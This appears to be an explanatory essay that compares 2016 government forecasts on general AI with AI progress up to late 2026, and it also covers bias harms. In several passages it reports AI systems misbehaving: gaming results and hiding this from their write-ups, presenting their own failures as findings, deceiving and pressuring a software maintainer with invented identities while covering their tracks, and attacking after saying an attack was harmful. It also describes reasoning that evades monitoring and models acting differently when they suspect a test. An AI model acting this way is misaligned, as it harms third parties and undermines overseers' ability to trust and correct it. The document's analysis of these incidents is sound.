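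Cotton-Barratt gave the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee a range of dates, including a 10% chance of a major change within 14 years. He said researchers might be too optimistic because they had chosen to work in the field, but that they knew the technology better than outsiders. The chair repeated the 10% figure in her next question, but the committee left it out when it quoted his evidence in its report. That figure would have been a good reason to make plans, while "decades away" sounds like a reason to wait, even though both descriptions came from much the same expert opinion.

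The White House also cited the history of AI research. In the passage that MIRI reprinted, officials described a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI and wrote, correctly as of 2016, that decades of attempts to cross it by expanding narrow systems had made little headway.

### What researchers published meanwhile

In June 2017, ten months before the Lords committee reported, a team working mostly at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*. The paper introduced the transformer, a type of neural network that compares all the words in a passage with one another at once, whereas earlier designs read them in order. This made training on huge amounts of text practical. The team tested the transformer mainly on translation, so a peer who came across the paper would have had little reason to connect it with general AI.

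OpenAI used the transformer for GPT-2, which it announced in February 2019. The company trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in a text, but the model could also answer questions and produce rough summaries. GPT-3, announced in May 2020, was more than a hundred times larger and could often pick up a new task from a few typed examples. Because predicting the next word is a very narrow task, OpenAI had succeeded by expanding a narrow system, an approach that had made very little progress before 2016.

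It would be unfair to fault the 2016 documents for missing these developments. Even the European Commission's White Paper was slightly too early, coming out three months before GPT-3. But a forecast based on decades of slow progress needed checking as soon as progress sped up.

### Could AI handle broad, unstructured tasks?

The White House asked researchers how a government would know that general AI was getting close. Some said the sign would be a single system that could handle a wider range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning. Others would look for one method replacing several, or for a solution to a specific problem such as transfer learning, which means applying what a system has learned to something new.

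AI has made striking progress on loosely defined tasks that people do on computers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that this figure rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026, doubling roughly every four and a half months. A 50% success rate is not very reliable, and METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Still, METR's own staff were struggling to keep up by November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

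*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on messier work, using real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. People judged whether the agents' results were at least as good as the professionals'. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 still failed more often than it succeeded, but such a large gain in about a year is hard to reconcile with the confidence of 2016.

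Employers may notice the failures more than the scores. The research group Epoch AI tested leading models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, which they counted as a failure because a person would still have to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. Epoch did hand over one job, making basic charts. In a November update, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for an employee.

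Ethan Mollick, who had given MPs and peers his views on superintelligence a year earlier, thought the newest models were close to a limited form of AGI, which he defined as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes how he asked the model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It built a website covering 35 major works, with notes drawn from Auden's scholarship, and Mollick thought this would have taken people months. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but had not detected any of them itself.

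Mollick's definition excludes physical work, and therefore the White House's housecleaning robot. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not seen during training. That October, 1X began taking orders for a household robot called NEO, but planned for its staff to steer it remotely through chores it had not learned. Robots have probably improved since then, and *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) made "physical AI" one of the year's themes. But tidying some rooms is a long way from doing all the housework as well as a person. Anyone who had treated the robot as the main warning sign would have missed most of AI's progress on computer-based work.

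### Has one method replaced several?

This sign has clearly appeared. In 2016, programs that translated text, recognised photographs and proved theorems usually worked on different principles. Companies now use transformers, or close relatives of them, for all three jobs, and one model can often do them all.

In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge found the proof with Claude and said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after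 several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also confirmed it.

The result matters for the sign the White House named because Claude is a general-purpose model. People use the same family of models to write software and answer customers' emails. Older methods are still in use, since Lean checks proofs by strict logical rules rather than with a neural network. But Claude could use Lean as a tool, much as a mathematician would, so nobody had to merge the two methods.

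By 2020, a single model, GPT-3, had done a modest amount of translation, arithmetic and question answering. If officials had been reporting on AI milestones, as the White House recommended in 2016, they could have included these results.

### Can AI apply what it has learned to new problems?

General-purpose models depend on transfer learning. A company trains a model on a vast collection of text, and the model can then help with a contract or a program that was not in the collection. By the standards of 2016, researchers have largely solved transfer learning.

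Original research is a harder test because the answer is not in the training data. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips. After an adjustment for speed, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older methods, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

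Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol did not mention the repeated runs in its write-up. Newer models that already knew about the human method scored higher but still could not fully match it, so finding the idea was not the only obstacle.

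*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article from July 2026, describes a similar outcome. Agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers and did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected the results. AI seems to do much better when it can check its own progress. A model can use Lean to check immediately whether a step in a proof is valid, but there's no equivalent for deciding whether a research question has a good answer.

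Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating AI research, but they also called recent progress "exceptionally fast". Their main test used models that their developers had already replaced by the time Owen and Bye published.

### Was "at least decades" wrong?

Nobody can say for certain yet. Only a decade has passed, and the models of late 2026 still fall short of a capable person at some cognitive tasks, especially those that require judgement over a long project. If general AI does not arrive until after 2036, the White House's sentence will have been literally correct, but so late an arrival now looks much less likely than it did in 2016.

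The Lords committee's judgement has held up less well because it described past progress rather than future progress. Researchers had published the main technique behind the later progress before the committee finished its work. Cotton-Barratt's 10% forecast has held up best, although one outcome can't prove it right. It at least gave MPs a reason to take the 2020s seriously.

Expert opinion has moved too. In a 2023 survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers, reported in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, respondents gave even odds that AI could outperform people at everything by 2047. That was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before, according to Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). When the question was when machines could take over every occupation, the date for even odds was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same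 thing, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. The survey also predates the agents of 2025 and 2026, so it is a poor guide to what researchers think now.

### Loss of control before general AI

MPs and officials had mostly talked as if dangerous AI would be general AI, but in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw dangerous behaviour from models that could not reliably do an office job.

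AISI tested whether agents could break into a simulated computer network. It gave them internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 test runs. Nine of those were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

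In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source program. It researched the program's maintainers, then invented several identities to pressure one of them to accept the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. In another case, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same test, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

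The agent deceived without being told to, because deception looked like a way to finish the task. Nate Soares of MIRI had warned the White House about a similar problem in 2016.

AISI was partly responsible. Some of its instructions wrongly implied there was no permitted solution, and it had not forbidden the agents from approaching people online. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. AISI had given the agents the internet connection, so they did not break out of their secure environment. They may also have thought the people they targeted were part of the exercise.

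AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated that last possibility in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They recreated the attack in a simulation and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person to the agent's summary of its earlier work. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone and was outside the rules. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every trial, even after 16 additions. When they then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 trials.

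The model often justified its actions poorly. For instance, it concluded that the maintainer must also be an AI because the maintainer's files included instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would hurt real people. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 did better, but Järviniemi and colleagues thought this might be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested. A model with such suspicions is not necessarily hiding a plan, but testers learn less from its good behaviour, as Bostrom had warned in 2014.

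It is hard to believe that AISI's report was a stunt to show off the developers' products, because in it a government body described its own mistakes at length. Some commentators had wondered whether the incidents were such a stunt, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic also hacked into companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. OpenAI's agents had communicated and cooperated with one another before they attacked Hugging Face.

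The incidents show that capable agents will sometimes ignore limits their operators took for granted. None of the incidents was a catastrophe or involved a system that people could not switch off, and AISI stopped its tests within an hour of finding the problem. How much worse such behavior could get can still only be forecast.

Experts behind the 2026 International AI Safety Report, published five months before AISI's incident, found early signs of the abilities that could lead to a loss of control, but thought current systems were not yet highly capable of it and disagreed widely about how likely it was, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. They also thought progress up to 2030 could slow, level off or speed up, as CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes. In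 2016, by contrast, the AAAI stated that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against alarm in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of April 2025. They accept that AI is powerful and compare it to electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods before electric motors made much difference. They argue that once models improve, companies must still turn them into products, and people and institutions must then learn to use them, which is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous.

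If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society has time to adapt, and ordinary precautions can handle much of the risk. Companies can limit what a system has access to, monitor it and require a person to approve important steps. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred making society more resilient over taking drastic measures against a superintelligence that may never exist. They took discrimination, job losses and concentrated power more seriously than a machine takeover. Their view is a more careful version of what many early policy documents assumed.

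Epoch's results on office work support part of their case, since a model that meets 65% of the requirements still needs someone to check everything. The July incident also supports it, because the maintainer of a small software project defeated Mythos 5 by reading its code carefully. AISI said standard computer security was still the most effective response.

But ordinary precautions only work if people take them. Even AISI, which specialises in dangerous AI, admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. It also said that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. A less careful organisation might have discovered the problem much later.

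The AI Futures Project's forecasters replied to the essay in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), arguing that people were already using chatbots in medicine and law, where Narayanan and Kapoor expected caution to slow adoption. They also expected AI to speed up its own development, which electricity could not do. Most of the disagreement depends on that last claim. Owen and Bye's test favours the sceptics for now, because a model that achieves 15% of a human improvement will not set off an intelligence explosion. But METR's estimates and the freelance scores have risen, so that result may not hold for long.

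### The present harms did occur

The early documents were right about a good deal, including that biased systems would treat people unfairly and that it would be hard to decide who was responsible.

In December 2025 the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the facial recognition software that British police use to search their national database of photographs. At one setting, the software wrongly suggested a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. ProPublica had found the same kind of problem in COMPAS, and AI Now had asked for strict rules on facial recognition in 2018.

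The other case is about hiring. Derek Mobley, a black job applicant over 40, says that more than 100 employers rejected him after he applied through software made by Workday. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed an age discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40 too. Workday denies the claim, and the court has not ruled that its software discriminates. But the judge had already decided that a software supplier, and not just the employer, might be liable. Legislators and committees had been asking this sort of question since 2016.

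The evidence on jobs is less clear. The International AI Safety Report found mixed effects on employment so far, according to Inside Privacy. Ten years after the White House's study of automation, it is still too early to say whether the worst predictions were right.

### How one model can raise both sets of concerns

In 2016 the two sets of concerns were about different systems, so a committee could reasonably study one and leave the other for later. COMPAS was already in use and could treat a defendant unfairly, but it could not write a computer virus. The superintelligence that might kill everyone in Bostrom's book was still hypothetical, so it raised no immediate questions about uses such as sorting job applications.

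A general-purpose model makes this separation much harder. An employer might use one to rank applicants, which could shut people out of work because of their age or race. A software company might use the same model as an agent that writes and tests code, which could lead to an attack on a stranger's computer. Both dangers come partly from how the developer trained the model.

Some of the same weaknesses may cause trouble in both settings. When researchers asked Mythos 5 whether an attack would hurt someone, it answered correctly, then attacked anyway. If a hiring model's behaviour similarly differed from its answers, an auditor who asked how it treated older applicants could get a fair-sounding answer and learn nothing about whom it rejected. The auditor would have to examine its decisions, as ProPublica did with COMPAS.

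A model's stated reasons are also less useful if it can rationalise a convenient conclusion. British data protection officials wanted organisations to explain automated decisions so that people could challenge them, and safety researchers want to read a model's reasoning to catch dangerous plans. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's own monitoring would probably not have flagged a similar incident at the company, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A rejected job applicant could similarly be misled by an explanation that sounds sensible but isn't the real reason.
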